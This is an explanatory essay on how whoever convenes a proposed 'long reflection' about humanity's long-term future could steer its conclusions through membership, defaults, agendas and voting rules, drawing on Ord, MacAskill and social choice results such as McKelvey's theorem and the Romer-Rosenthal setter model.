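# Agenda-setting power in a long reflection: how those who convene and structure it can steer its conclusions

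## What a long reflection is and what its organiser would decide

The long reflection is a proposed period in which humanity, already safe from catastrophe, debates what is valuable before making irreversible decisions about the long-term future. The usual example of such a decision is settling other star systems, and another is committing permanently to one set of values. The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill, both prominent in effective altruism (a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good), developed and popularised the idea.

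Ord described the long reflection in his book *The Precipice* (2020) as the second of three phases. Humanity first reduces existential risk, meaning the risk of extinction or any other permanent loss of its potential. It then works out how best to use that potential, and acts on the answer only afterwards. In a passage reproduced in the blog post *Reading List Preview* (2022), Ord says the aim is a final answer to which kind of future is best for humanity. Reflection might uncover the true answer, if moral questions have one. Failing that, it might find the answer people would converge on under an ideal process. If convergence is also out of reach, Ord would settle for "the best possible conciliation between the remaining perspectives", and in a note he discusses deals that divide the galaxies among different worldviews.

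Estimates of how long this would take vary enormously. EA Forum's *Long reflection*, an encyclopedia entry on a discussion site for effective altruists, cites "centuries (or more)" from Ord, perhaps tens of thousands of years from a 2019 research agenda, and perhaps a million years from MacAskill. In 80,000 Hours' *Will MacAskill fears our descendants will probably see us as moral monsters* (2018), an interview for the podcast of a careers-advice nonprofit, MacAskill pictured some 10 billion people debating for 10,000 years. He thinks almost nothing would be lost by waiting. Felix Stocker's critical essay *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* (2020) quotes his reasoning that humanity may be around for billions of years, so 10,000 hardly register. Even out of one billion years, 10,000 is one part in 100,000, equivalent to about seven hours of an eighty-year life. This argument depends on the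 safety that Ord puts first, because a yearly risk of one in 100,000 adds up to nearly a 10% chance of disaster over 10,000 years.

In January 2026, MacAskill used the word "viatopia" for a halfway stage from which society is likely to reach a future close to the best one possible, even if nobody yet knows what that future is. His essay *Viatopia* (2026) was published by Forethought, a research nonprofit that studies the transition to AI far more capable than people. He describes the long reflection as one proposal for what a viatopia could look like, and says there may be others. In a footnote to the EA Forum version, *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* (2026), he adds that the reflection might not take long, because superintelligent AI could supply so much thinking. *For A Deep Reflection*, a blog essay in favour of the idea, suggests that a few years of AI-assisted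 reflection might achieve more than humans could in 1,000.

MacAskill's conditions for a viatopia include "structuring collective deliberations so that better arguments and ideas win out over time" and enough stability that nobody can easily overturn the structures. Someone therefore has to design the deliberation, and the design is meant to last. Wei Dai, a writer on philosophy and AI risk, objected in a comment on the forum version that people disagree strongly about which arguments are better. If he is right, the designer must either pick a standard of good argument that some participants reject or use a procedure to settle which arguments are better.

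### The organiser's powers

An organiser here is whoever convenes a deliberation and sets its membership, questions, procedure or end date. It may be a person, a state, a committee or an AI system. An agenda setter only decides which options people vote on and in what order. One body could hold all nine powers in the table below, or each could belong to a different body.

| Power | What its holder settles | For instance, in a long reflection |
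|---|---|---|
| Membership | Who takes part, and with what weight | Whether AI systems have a vote, and whether anyone speaks for future generations |
| Questions | What people have to answer | "Should we settle other galaxies?" or "Who should own them?" |
| Options | Which answers people may choose from | Whether leaving the galaxies empty is on the list |
| Order | What comes first | The ethics of population size before space law, or after it |
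| Default | What stands if the current proposal fails | A continued pause, or freedom for anyone to launch |
| Right to propose | Who may put forward a new option | Any participant, or only a drafting committee |
| Evidence | Which facts, arguments and experts people meet | Which AI model briefs them, and on whose instructions |
| Voting rule | How much support settles a matter | A simple majority, three quarters, everyone |
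| End date | When debate stops and action starts | After a fixed century, or once opinions stop moving |

Ord and MacAskill say very little about who would hold any of these. Ord writes of what "we" would reflect on, and the blogger behind *Reading List Preview* asks who that is. Ord compares the long reflection to the Renaissance, but most people alive then had no part in it. The blogger also suspects that a long reflection will attract reflective people, and that they may come to treat disagreement as a failure to reflect.

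In 80,000 Hours' 2020 interview *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, Ord explained that he chose his pronoun because he was asking what humanity would do if it could think and act as a single coordinated agent. This is a reasonable way to argue that reflection should come before action, but it leaves out the organiser, because a single agent does not need a chair or an agenda. When the interviewer, Arden Koehler, suggested that a real long reflection might look more like politics, Ord accepted that this was a serious challenge. He wants a consensus that people would still accept in a thousand years, rather than a truce that mirrors the current balance of power. He thinks this would take great effort, but he did not say who would make that effort. Some of this vagueness is deliberate, since he thinks the present generation can leave the design of an ideal world to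 the next.

MacAskill addressed these decisions more directly in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours. He named four things that anyone planning a viatopia has to settle: how widely to distribute power, which beings should have it, when to take the major decisions, and whether to take them by voting, by auction or in some other way. His list, which he offered as partial, covers membership, timing and the voting rule but omits the choice of questions, their order, the default and the right to propose. His host, Rob Wiblin, compared the exercise to a constitutional convention, and MacAskill, who has proposed a convention on AI, thought it was a great analogy. As he recalled it, about 40 people in a room debated for three months what the United States should look like, and they agreed on a set of procedures.

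He also argued there for spreading power widely, because any single actor probably has the wrong moral view and would keep it even after reflecting. This is a reason against having a lone organiser, but it does not settle much about agendas, since a society can give everyone a vote and still let one office write the ballot.

Critics have paid more attention to who would enforce a long reflection. Stocker points out that 10,000 years is about 500 generations, most of whom would give up gains for very distant descendants. A group that expected to benefit from reaching the galaxies first would have reason to break the pause, and the more people expected a breach, the less anyone would gain by holding back. He concludes that only authoritarian institutions could prevent this. Humanity would have to create them beforehand, and so would make some of its largest political decisions before the debate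 about them began. The economist Robin Hanson makes a related complaint in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022). MacAskill admits a "lock-in paradox", in which people must lock in some institutions to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values. Hanson answers that a central power strong enough to promote a long reflection could itself lock in values, and that MacAskill overlooks this risk in his own remedy.

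Stocker concedes that his case is weaker if AI shortens the reflection to a few years, since fewer people would have to wait and they would have less time to be tempted to defect. He adds that people would still have to build the machine first, and could go wrong while doing so. A shorter reflection would not fix a badly drawn agenda and, if anything, would give participants less time to notice the problem.

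### Three blocs and a cycle

Power over the order of votes is easy to underestimate. Suppose that three blocs of equal size have talked for as long as they want and must now decide what to do with the distant galaxies. They could (a) fill them with as many happy lives as possible, (b) leave them untouched, or (c) divide them among the blocs, each to use its share as it likes.

Bloc 1 ranks the options a, b, c. It wants the happy lives, but prefers leaving the galaxies empty to letting a rival fill some of them badly. Bloc 2 ranks them b, c, a, because it wants wilderness and a division would at least keep its own third wild. Bloc 3 ranks them c, a, b, because it wants a share of its own and regards an empty galaxy as a waste.

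In head-to-head votes, a beats b with the support of blocs 1 and 3, b beats c with the support of blocs 1 and 2, and c beats a with the support of blocs 2 and 3. This pattern is called a majority cycle, and it occurs here even though each bloc ranks the options in a consistent order. The example therefore has no Condorcet winner, which is an option that beats every other option in a head-to-head majority vote.

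Let the agenda setter choose two options for a first vote and then match the winner against the third. Only three such agendas exist.

| First vote | Enters last | Result under sincere voting | Result under strategic voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| a against b | c | a wins, then c beats a: **c** | **b** |
| b against c | a | b wins, then a beats b: **a** | **c** |
| a against c | b | c wins, then b beats c: **b** | **a** |

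Sincere voters choose whichever of the two options on the table they prefer and ignore later votes. When they vote on a cycle of three options, the option that enters last always wins. Each option in the cycle beats one rival and loses to the other, so the winner of the first vote has already beaten the only rival it can beat and loses to the remaining option. An agenda setter who wants c therefore holds c back until the second vote, and the minutes will show two free votes, each won by two blocs to one.

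The first agenda ends in c, bloc 1's worst option, but bloc 1 could avoid this by looking ahead. If a wins the first vote, c will win the second. If b wins the first vote, it will also win the second. The first vote therefore decides between c and b, so bloc 1 should vote for b even though it prefers a. Bloc 2 votes for b anyway, so b wins. This is strategic voting, which means voting based on the final outcome that each result would lead to. It requires the blocs to know one another's rankings, and it upsets the setter's first plan. But each agenda still produces a different winner, as the table's last column shows, so a setter who expects strategic voting can get any of the three options by choosing the right agenda.

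### Preferences along one line

Cycles are not inevitable. Suppose the blocs are choosing only how long to wait before anyone may settle another galaxy, and the options are 100, 1,000 and 10,000 years. Bloc 1 prefers the shortest wait, bloc 2 the middle one and bloc 3 the longest. Each bloc likes options less the further they are from its favourite on either side. Such preferences are called single-peaked.

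The 1,000-year wait then beats 100 years with the votes of blocs 2 and 3, and beats 10,000 years with the votes of blocs 1 and 2. It is therefore a Condorcet winner, and it wins under all three agendas because it beats whichever option it faces, whether it enters early or last. Voters can't defeat it by looking ahead to later votes either. The same result holds for any odd number of voters with single-peaked preferences on one line. The winner is the favourite of the median voter, who has as many voters' favourites on one side as on the other. Against any longer wait, the median voter and everyone who favours a shorter wait than the median voter does form a majority for the median voter's favourite. The same reasoning applies against any shorter wait.

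Here the agenda setter gains no power from choosing the order of votes, but can still gain it by choosing the options. A setter who keeps the 1,000-year wait off the ballot leaves bloc 2 to choose between two extremes. The protection against manipulating the order also depends on everyone placing the options along a single line. The blocs' dispute over the galaxies was about both how many lives to create and who should control them, and most questions about the best future mix several such concerns. McKelvey's theorem shows that when options differ in more than one respect, a sequence of majority votes can end far from where it started.

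### If nobody means to vote

A long reflection could reach its conclusions through agreement or compromise instead of majority vote. Ord hopes first that it will find the truth or that people's views will converge. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that he puts most hope in compromise through trade between people with different moral views. Those who care mainly about the Earth and its surroundings could look after that region, while those who want as many flourishing lives as possible could take the remote galaxies. Each side might get 99.99% of what it would have chosen alone. He expects less from trade between groups that both want as much of the universe as they can get, and his biggest worry is that a system of trade would reward blackmail.

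Voting theory still matters because disagreement may well survive discussion. MacAskill thinks the outcome of reflection could range from large parts of humanity converging to all 8 billion people holding different views. Trade would also require collective choices, because somebody must fix what each party owns and which bargains are lawful before anyone can bargain. MacAskill fears that society might outlaw what a minority values most. Under a unanimity rule, anyone content with the default can block every proposal, so whoever chose the default has already decided much of the outcome. For example, Stocker wonders why people absorbed in a collective philosophy project would ever want to stop, and if stopping requires everyone's consent, one contented faction can prolong the reflection for everyone else.

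## What a sequence of majority votes can reach: McKelvey's theorem and its limits

The three blocs in the galaxy example had only three options, and the agenda setter could only change their order. Many decisions about the long-term future have far more options, because the options differ by degree. A plan for settling other star systems, for instance, might send more or fewer people and give a central authority more or less control over them. Voting theorists draw such plans as points on a map with one axis for each issue. Each voter has an ideal point, the plan they like best. In the simplest version, called Euclidean preferences, a voter prefers whichever of two plans is closer to that point.

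When the map has only one axis, the median voter's favourite wins in any order of votes. In 1967 the economist Charles Plott worked out when a map with more axes has a stable point, meaning one that no other point can beat. Miller (2014), in *The Spatial Model of Social Choice and Voting*, gives the condition for an odd number of voters with Euclidean preferences and different ideal points. One voter's ideal point must be the stable point, and the other voters must form pairs whose ideal points lie on opposite sides of it, on a straight line through it. Any move away from the stable point then pleases at most one member of each pair and displeases the voter in the middle, so it can't win a majority.

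This condition is hard to meet. With three voters, all the ideal points must lie on one straight line, and the stable point disappears if any of them is even slightly off the line. The condition is easier to meet when several voters share the central ideal point. That point is then stable as long as every line through it has fewer than half of the voters on each side.

McKelvey (1976), in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control*, showed that when no stable point exists, every point on the map belongs to a single majority cycle. An agenda setter can therefore start anywhere, hold a finite series of votes between the current winner and a new proposal, and finish anywhere else, even at a point that every voter likes less than the starting point.

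The 1976 theorem assumes two or more issues, Euclidean preferences and sincere voting. To use it, a setter also has to know what everyone wants. *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (McKelvey 1979) relaxes the assumption about preferences, requiring only that they be continuous and that no two voters' preferences coincide even over a small region of the map. Sincere voting is not always necessary either. In the model of *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (2022), a setter who chooses each proposal after seeing the last result gets the same outcome from voters who look ahead as from sincere ones.

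### Three votes that leave everyone worse off

The proof relies on reflecting the current plan across the straight line through two voters' ideal points. The reflected plan is as far from each ideal point as the current plan is, so both voters like the two plans equally. A plan slightly short of the reflection is closer to both ideal points, so both voters prefer it to the current plan. If there are only three voters, these two are a majority, and the setter can ignore the third.

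Suppose three voters are choosing a level of settlement and a level of central control, written as a pair of numbers measured relative to what voter A wants. A wants few settlers and little control, so A's ideal point is (0, 0). B wants more settlers but the same amount of control, so B's ideal point is (6, 0). C wants a middling number of settlers and much more control, so C's ideal point is (3, 6). Voting starts from (3, 2), the average of the three ideal points, which looks like a fair compromise.

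| Vote | Winning plan | Distance from A | Distance from B | Distance from C | In favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (3, 2) | 3.61 | 3.61 | 4.00 | |
| 1 | (3, −1.9) | 3.55 | 3.55 | 7.90 | A and B |
| 2 | (9.2, 1.2) | 9.28 | 3.42 | 7.84 | B and C |
| 3 | (−4.4, 8.0) | 9.13 | 13.12 | 7.67 | A and C |

The final plan has fewer settlers than even A wants and more central control than even C wants. It is further from each voter's ideal than the starting plan was, so all three preferred the starting plan. Yet each voted for two of the three changes. Each change a voter supported moved the plan less than 0.2 closer to that voter's ideal, while the one change the voter opposed moved it between 3.9 and 9.7 further away.

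A setter with views of their own would rarely want a plan that everyone dislikes, but the same method lets whichever of the three sets the agenda turn the compromise at (3, 2) into their own favourite in two votes. If A proposes moving straight from (3, 2) to (0, 0), B and C vote it down, since both are nearer to (3, 2). A can instead propose (3, −1.9) first, which B supports. That plan is 7.9 away from C, while (0, 0) is only 6.7 away, so C then votes with A for (0, 0). B could use the same detour to reach (6, 0), with C's help in the second vote. C could start with (6.1, 3.55), which B supports, and then win A's vote for (3, 6).

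With more voters, the setter reflects the plan across a median line, a line with no more than half of the ideal points on either side. Everyone whose ideal point is on the line or beyond it prefers a point slightly short of the reflection to the current plan, and when the number of voters is odd, they are a majority. If all the median lines cross at one point, that point is stable and Plott's condition holds. If they don't, the setter can always find a median line that takes the plan further from the middle of the electorate. After enough of these moves, the plan is so remote that a majority will accept the setter's target as an improvement.

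The commonly used name "McKelvey–Schofield chaos theorem" combines two results about different kinds of movement. In *Instability of Simple Dynamic Games* (Schofield, 1978), outcomes shift gradually, whereas each vote in the table jumps across the line joining two ideal points. If the first change had moved smoothly down from (3, 2), A and B would have stopped supporting it at (3, 0), on the line between their ideal points.

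Miller explains that on a map with two axes, gradual movement essentially stays inside the Pareto set, the plans that nobody can improve on without making someone else worse off. Here that set is the triangle with corners A, B and C. With three or more issues, gradual movement can leave the set. A rule that allows only small amendments may therefore keep a debate about two issues inside the Pareto set but fail to do so when the debate covers more.

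### How far one vote can go

McKelvey's theorem applies whether an electorate misses Plott's condition narrowly or by a wide margin, but the number of votes a setter must hold is very different in the two cases. Theorists measure the distance from Plott's condition with the yolk, the smallest circle that touches every median line. (With three or more issues, it is the smallest ball that touches every median plane or its higher-dimensional equivalent.) The centre of the yolk marks the middle of the electorate, and its radius, r, measures how far the voters are from having a stable point. If r is zero, all the median lines cross at one point and Plott's condition holds.

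In the example, the median lines are the triangle's three sides and every line that passes through a corner and crosses the opposite side. The smallest circle touching all of them is the triangle's inscribed circle. Its radius is the triangle's area divided by half the triangle's perimeter, or about 18/9.71 = 1.85. The circle's centre is at about (3, 1.85), very close to the starting plan.

One vote can move the plan at most 2r, or about 3.7, further from this centre. Suppose a plan is at distance d from the centre. In any given direction, a majority prefers only the points between the plan and its reflection across the median line perpendicular to that direction. Every median line touches the yolk, so the furthest such a line can be from the plan is d + r, on the far side of the yolk. The reflection is then 2(d + r) from the plan and d + 2r from the centre.

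The three votes in the table took the plan from 0.15 to 3.75, 6.23 and 9.62 units from the centre, so each stayed within the limit. A setter would need at least 27 votes to get the plan 100 units from the centre.

Suppose a plan lies a distance h from a median line that just touches the yolk, on the same side as the yolk's centre. If the setter reflects the plan across that line, it moves outward, and the square of its distance from the centre grows by 4hr. For the first vote h was 2, so a full reflection would have increased the square by about 14.8 and put the plan 3.85 from the centre. The actual proposal stopped slightly short of that.

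If C's ideal point moves from (3, 6) to (3, 0.1), the three voters lie almost on a straight line. McKelvey's theorem still applies, and the setter can still reach any point in principle. But the yolk's radius falls to about 0.05, so each vote can move the plan outward by only 0.1. Starting from the centre, the setter would need more than 90 votes to move the plan as far out as the three votes in the table did.

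Feld, Grofman and Miller (1989), in *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games*, argued from such limits that a setter can reach central outcomes much more easily than extreme ones. One vote can move the group from any plan outside the yolk to one inside it. Reaching any plan closer to the centre than the current one takes at most two votes, however small the yolk is. Moving outward takes many votes if the yolk is small, and to move outward by nearly the maximum possible at each vote, the plan has to swing from one side of the map to the other. Participants would probably notice proposals swinging between opposite extremes, although the theorem does not imply that they would object.

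A limit on the size of amendments would slow the setter down more as the plan gets farther from the centre. In an example from the same paper, the yolk has a radius of 1 and no proposal may be more than 6 units from the current plan. When the plan is 2 units from the centre, the limit has no effect, and the setter can still move it outward by 2 units in one vote. At 10 units from the centre, one vote can move the plan outward by at most about 0.6 units, and at 30 units by at most 0.2.

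The opposite rule can help too. Feld and Grofman, in *Stability induced by no quibbling*, found that outcomes become stable if voters refuse to consider proposals too similar to the current plan. In the triangle, a ban on proposals within 3.71 units of the current plan would make the yolk's centre unbeatable, because every point that beats the centre lies closer than that. But such a rule would also block small corrections that everyone wanted.

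These limits don't restrict outcomes much in the triangle itself. The voters' ideal points are only 3.5 to 4.1 units from the centre, roughly as far as one outward vote can reach, which is why each voter could get their favourite plan in two votes. How much the limits restrict outcomes depends on the size of the yolk relative to the spread of opinion, which in turn depends on who votes.

### Who is in the room

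For a large electorate with one broad spread of opinion, the yolk is usually tiny. Miller reports a proof by Craig Tovey that the expected radius approaches zero as the number of voters grows, if their ideal points are drawn at random from a continuous distribution with a clear centre. In simulations with several hundred voters, the radius was about a quarter of that for most small groups. It appears to shrink in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of voters, so 100 times as many voters would mean a tenth of the radius. If billions of people voted individually in a long reflection, and their opinions were spread around a common centre, a setter who could only choose the sequence of majority votes would have very little room to steer the outcome.

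Polarisation weakens this protection. Miller describes a chamber with 218 members in one cluster and 217 in another, much like the modern US House of Representatives. Its yolk is far larger than it would be if the same number of members were evenly scattered, and it sits against the inner edge of the majority cluster. If a single member changed sides, the yolk would move to the other cluster.

An organiser can also make the yolk larger by reducing the number of voters. Ord's fallback for a long reflection is a conciliation between whatever perspectives remain. A natural way to arrange this would be to give each perspective a delegate. If three delegates then voted by simple majority, the setter would be in the same position as in the three-voter triangle, however many billions of people the delegates represented.

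Checking how much room a setter has can be hard, even for someone who knows every ideal point. In 1986 McKelvey proposed a shortcut that finds the yolk from a limited set of median lines, which on a two-issue map are those passing through at least two ideal points. Others later showed that this set can be too small. Hu and Bailey (2024), in *On the Approximability of the Yolk in the Spatial Model of Voting*, proved that with two issues and an odd number of voters, the shortcut gives at least half the true radius. With an even number of voters, or with three or more issues, it can give an arbitrarily small fraction of the true radius. An auditor who relied on it could wrongly conclude that a powerful setter had little room to steer the outcome.

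One extra member can leave the agenda setter unable to steer the outcome. If a fourth voter with an ideal point at (3, 2) joins the triangle, a majority becomes three votes out of four. The new voter opposes any move away from (3, 2), so a change needs the support of A, B and C. No plan is better than (3, 2) for all three, so the sequence in the table can't begin. Miller notes that any four voters have at least one unbeaten point, although with six or more voters an even number seldom helps.

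Bhattacharya and Ciardiello (2026), in *On accessibility of the core in mutidimensional spatial majority voting situations*, studied electorates with an even number of voters and a single stable point. They proved that a finite series of sincere majority votes can lead to that point from any starting position, even though it may not beat every alternative directly. An assembly with a stable point may therefore still depend on its agenda setter to reach it, and a setter who prefers an outcome along the way can try to end the voting there.

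Letting participants decide who gets a vote does not fully remove the organiser's control over membership. *Disenfranchisement in Spatial Voting Games* (Lageschulte and Nishimura, 2026) models elections in which members vote on changing the membership. Each member compares the outcome they expect from the present group with the one they expect from the proposed group. If there is one issue and the group always picks the median position, no proposal to change the membership can win. With two or more issues, some groups will vote to change their membership under any decision method that follows the members when they all agree. Votes on membership can also cycle, and the cycles can be of any length.

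Their main example starts with members who differ only from left to right. A newcomer, such as a scientist who wants action on an urgent problem, raises a second issue and takes the middle position on the old one. This moves the expected outcome toward the newcomer's position on the second issue but leaves it in the middle on the first. Every existing member is now further from the outcome, so they all gain by expelling the newcomer. To stay, the newcomer has to side with the left or the right, so that one side gains from keeping them.

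Members in the model consider only the current vote, whereas real members might keep someone whose arguments they valued. Even so, the result is awkward for a long reflection, where people who raise neglected moral questions and have no stake in the older disputes should be welcome. Unless the organiser guarantees them a place, they may have to join a faction to keep one.

### Raising the threshold

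A supermajority rule can prevent cycles by making every change harder. In *Consistent Majority Rules over Compact Sets of Alternatives*, Greenberg (1979) calculated how high the threshold has to be. He assumed that the options form a bounded region with no gaps or dents, and that voters' preferences are continuous and convex, which roughly means that voters don't prefer two opposite extremes to the compromises between them. If the region has m dimensions and a change needs more than m/(m + 1) of all votes, at least one option can't be defeated. At any lower threshold, some electorates have no such option.

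A change therefore needs more than two thirds of the votes with two issues, more than three quarters with three, and more than 90% with nine. Greenberg found a similar threshold, (T − 1)/T, for a list of T separate options. The three blocs had three options, and each lost to another with exactly two thirds of the votes against it. A rule requiring more than two thirds would have stopped that cycle.

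Greenberg's thresholds have to work for every possible electorate, including very unusual ones. Miller found that in an evenly scattered chamber of 435 voters with two issues, an unbeaten point exists once a change needs 230 votes, or about 53%. He found the same in his polarised chamber.

Caplin and Nalebuff (1988), in *On 64%-Majority Rule*, found a threshold that does not keep rising with the number of issues. A 64% rule prevents cycles if the electorate meets two conditions. The first concerns individual preferences, and Euclidean preferences satisfy it. The second is that opinions across the population form a single mass that thins out towards the edges (technically, the density of voters is concave over a convex region). The exact ceiling on the threshold is 1 − 1/e, or about 63.2%. Caplin and Nalebuff (1991), in *Aggregation and Social Choice*, added that under such a rule, given suitable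 conditions, nothing can beat the mean voter's favourite.

The triangle shows why the condition about opinions matters. The starting plan, (3, 2), is exactly the average of the three ideal points, yet it lost the first vote by two to one. All three votes in the table would have had the same result under a 64% rule, because two votes out of three is a 67% majority. Three separate voters, or three disciplined blocs, do not form a single mass of opinion, so the theorem does not apply to them. A long reflection could well end with a few such camps, since people who keep talking may settle into a small number of coherent worldviews.

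Supermajority rules also strengthen whoever sets the default. A higher threshold leaves more plans that nobody can overturn, and if voting starts from one of them, it stays in force. Under a unanimity rule, no plan in the triangle can be overturned, so A wins if the default is (0, 0) and B wins if it is (6, 0).

Miller warns that a large set of unbeatable plans makes a voting body unresponsive to changes in its members' preferences. This is a serious problem for a long reflection, because the point of holding one is to let people change their minds. If nine issues were at stake and the organiser adopted Greenberg's threshold, a tenth of the participants could keep the default in place even after debate had turned everyone else against it.

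### A path is not a prediction

McKelvey's theorem became famous as the "chaos theorem". Fiorina and Shepsle's *Equilibrium, Disequilibrium, and the General Possibility of a Science of Politics* (1980) discusses the popular reading that "anything can happen" under majority rule. Some scholars had concluded that a science of politics was impossible, while others were less worried. Law & Liberty's *Federalist 10 and the Chaos Theorem, Part I* calls the name somewhat misleading, because many readers, including academics, take it to mean that majority decisions wander at random.

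McKelvey proved that a path exists between any two points, but not that an assembly will follow it or that its decisions will be unpredictable. If one person controls the agenda and everyone votes sincerely, the outcome may be very predictable to anyone who knows what that person wants. The theorem also doesn't establish how often majorities cycle in practice, which only records of real votes can show.

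The setter's own interests also limit where the votes will end. The lecture slides *Spatial Voting (Multiple Dimensions)*, which call the "chaos" reading a common misinterpretation, present a theorem by Dougherty and Edward about the last round of voting. If the last proposer knows everyone's preferences and chooses the winning plan closest to their own ideal point, the result always lies in the Pareto set. Such a proposer would not leave the three voters at (−4.4, 8.0). This gives the other participants only limited protection, because the Pareto set contains every voter's favourite, including the proposer's.

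Feld and colleagues think the chaos theorems matter most where no one competes to make proposals, as when one person has a monopoly over the agenda. Even then, the setter needs more than the power to order votes. They must also know everyone's preferences and be free to add as many proposals as the path requires. Voters, in turn, must respond to tiny differences, such as the gain of 0.05 that won A and B over in the first vote.

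Above all, the setter has to control who may propose and when voting stops. Once the plan has reached (−4.4, 8.0), any of the three voters allowed to make proposals could suggest returning to (3, 2), which would pass unanimously. A setter who wants the final plan to last has to end the voting before anyone can propose this.

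## Agenda control when voters look ahead: defaults, deadlines and bundled issues

A setter who controls both who may propose and when voting stops can steer the outcome with a single vote if people dislike the default. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) models an official, such as a school superintendent, who proposes a budget that voters can only accept or reject. If they reject it, spending reverts to a default level set by law. The official wants the largest budget that will pass. The median voter can't hold out for a better proposal, because nobody else may make one.

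Suppose the assembly in a long reflection must decide how many centuries to wait before anyone may settle another galaxy. The median voter wants 4 centuries, the setter wants 10, and everyone prefers a wait closer to their own ideal. If the default is 0, so that anyone may launch at once, the setter can propose 8. The median voter finds 0 and 8 equally bad, since both are 4 centuries from their ideal, and everyone who wants a longer wait than the median voter prefers 8. Romer and Rosenthal assume that indifferent voters vote yes, so 8 passes. If the default is 3, the setter can get only 5. Each century added to the default shortens the resulting wait by a century, until the default reaches 4. If the default is between 4 and 10, no majority will accept a longer wait, so the default stands.

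A worse default therefore helps the setter. Romer and Rosenthal drew a conclusion they admitted looks perverse: a large majority of voters may be better off if the setter can impose some tax without asking them. The tax pays for a tolerable default, so voters have less to fear from rejecting the setter's proposal. *The twilight of the setter?*, by Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal, later found support for this in Oregon's school budgets, where a higher default sharply limited the setter's power.

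In the 1978 model, the setter cannot choose the default, but an organiser of a long reflection might choose both the default and the proposal. An organiser who wanted a ten-century wait could set a default that the median voter fears, such as a violent race for the galaxies, and offer the wait as the only alternative. Looking ahead would not help the voters, because there would be no later vote. But few assemblies work this way. In *The Setter Model* (2012), Rosenthal himself wrote that the model puts "enormous, restrictive structure on the political process".

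### Agendas fixed in advance

When there is more than one vote, voters who look ahead can partly protect themselves, at least if the setter has to publish the whole list of proposals beforehand and stick to it. Each proposal on the list faces the current default, and the winner becomes the default for the next vote. The political scientists Kenneth Shepsle and Barry Weingast worked out in 1984 what a setter can achieve under these rules. The conference version of their paper, *Uncovered Sets and Sophisticated Voting Outcomes with Implications for Agenda Institutions* (1981), already contained the main conclusion that the way an institution builds its agenda limits what majorities can choose.

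Their result is that strategic voters confine the setter to options that the initial default does not cover. Option x covers option y if a majority prefers x to y and every option that beats x also beats y. In *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature*, Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2023) restate this as a two-step rule, under which the setter can get any option that beats the default or beats another option that beats the default.

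The triangle of voters A, B and C shows why two steps are enough. With sincere voters, A moved the plan from (3, 2) to A's favourite, (0, 0), by proposing (3, −1.9) first. Against strategic voters, A has to list the same two proposals in the opposite order, with (0, 0) first. If (0, 0) wins the first vote, it then beats (3, −1.9) with the votes of A and C. If (0, 0) loses, (3, −1.9) then beats (3, 2) with the votes of A and B. Strategic voters therefore treat the first vote as a choice between (0, 0) and (3, −1.9), and A and C choose (0, 0).

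The setter gains nothing from longer detours. The setter can no longer get to the plan at (−4.4, 8.0), which took three sincere votes to reach and which all three voters liked less than (3, 2). A default covers every option that all the voters like less, because any majority that prefers a third option to the default must also prefer it to the one they all like less.

The yolk also limits how far a plan can move. Since one vote can move a plan outward by at most twice the yolk's radius, r, two steps can move it at most 4r, however long the list of proposals. In the triangle this limit is about 7.4 units, enough to reach any voter's favourite, but it falls to about 0.2 when the three ideal points lie almost on a line.

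When the three blocs disagreed about the galaxies, none of their three options covered another, so a setter could get strategic voters to choose any of them by putting the votes in the right order. Theorists call the options that no other option covers the uncovered set. *Sophisticated voting outcomes and agenda control* (Banks, 1985) showed that strategic voting may produce only some of the options in that set.

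These results assume that voters know one another's preferences. According to *Agendas, Strategic Voting, and Signaling with Incomplete Information*, the two-step rule can fail without that knowledge, and a committee may even pass over a Condorcet winner that nearly all its members like best.

### A setter who can adapt

Someone who runs a deliberation can usually choose the next proposal after seeing the last result. Ali and colleagues analysed this kind of control in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (published version, 2023). In their model, an odd number of voters start with a default. In each of a fixed number of rounds, an agenda setter, who has no vote, makes a proposal, and a majority decides whether it replaces the current default. The option left after the last round takes effect. Everyone knows everyone else's preferences, and nobody can make binding promises.

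It is not obvious whether this setter is stronger than one with a fixed list, because the setter can respond to events but cannot threaten voters with a later proposal that the setter would not want to make. Ali and colleagues illustrate the result with four options and three voters.

| | First choice | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setter | w | x | y | z |
| Voter 1 | z | w | x | y |
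| Voter 2 | x | y | z | w |
| Voter 3 | y | z | w | x |

The default is z, the setter's last choice. Majorities prefer y to z, x to y and w to x, so a chain of majority votes leads from z to w, the setter's first choice. But all three voters prefer z to w, so the default covers w. The best outcome a setter with a fixed list can get is x, by proposing x first and y second.

The adaptable setter needs only to propose the "favourite improvement" on the current default, which is the option the setter likes best among those that beat the default. The favourite improvement on z is y, on y it is x, and on x it is w. In the last round, the favourite improvement is sure to pass because no further vote follows. Working backwards from there gives the final outcome for each default and each number of rounds left.

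| Current default | One round left | Two rounds left | Three rounds left |
|---|---|---|---|
| z | y | x | **w** |
| y | x | w | w |
| x | w | w | w |
| w | w | w | w |

Suppose two rounds are left, the default is z and the setter proposes y. If the voters reject y, z goes into the last round and loses to y there. If they accept it, y goes into the last round and loses to x. They are therefore choosing between y and x as the final outcome, and voters 1 and 2 prefer x, so the proposal passes.

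With three rounds left, rejecting y leads to x and accepting it leads to w. Voters 1 and 3 prefer w to x, so they accept y. They accept x in the second round and w in the third for the same reason. The setter gets w, although every voter would rather have kept z.

Voter 1's first vote replaces their favourite option with their least favourite. The vote is sensible because z has no chance of surviving and the realistic alternative to w is x, which voter 1 ranks lower. All three voters would gain from a pact to reject every proposal, but in the last round voters 2 and 3 would both do better by breaking it and accepting y. Ali and colleagues leave open how far organised voting blocs could prevent this.

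The setter could also propose w at once. Voters 1 and 3 would accept it, because rejecting it would lead to x. The minutes would then record a single proposal and a clear majority for it, so an auditor would find no suspicious series of votes.

The paper's main theorem gives the conditions under which this works. A choice is manipulable if, for every option except the setter's favourite, there is another option that both the setter and a majority prefer. Suppose there are finitely many options, nobody is indifferent between any two of them, and the number of rounds is at least one less than the number of options. If the choice is manipulable, the setter then gets their favourite whatever the default. If it is not, there is at least one default from which they fail to get it. When options vary continuously, enough rounds bring the result arbitrarily close to the setter's favourite. The outcome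 is the same if the first successful proposal ends the debate.

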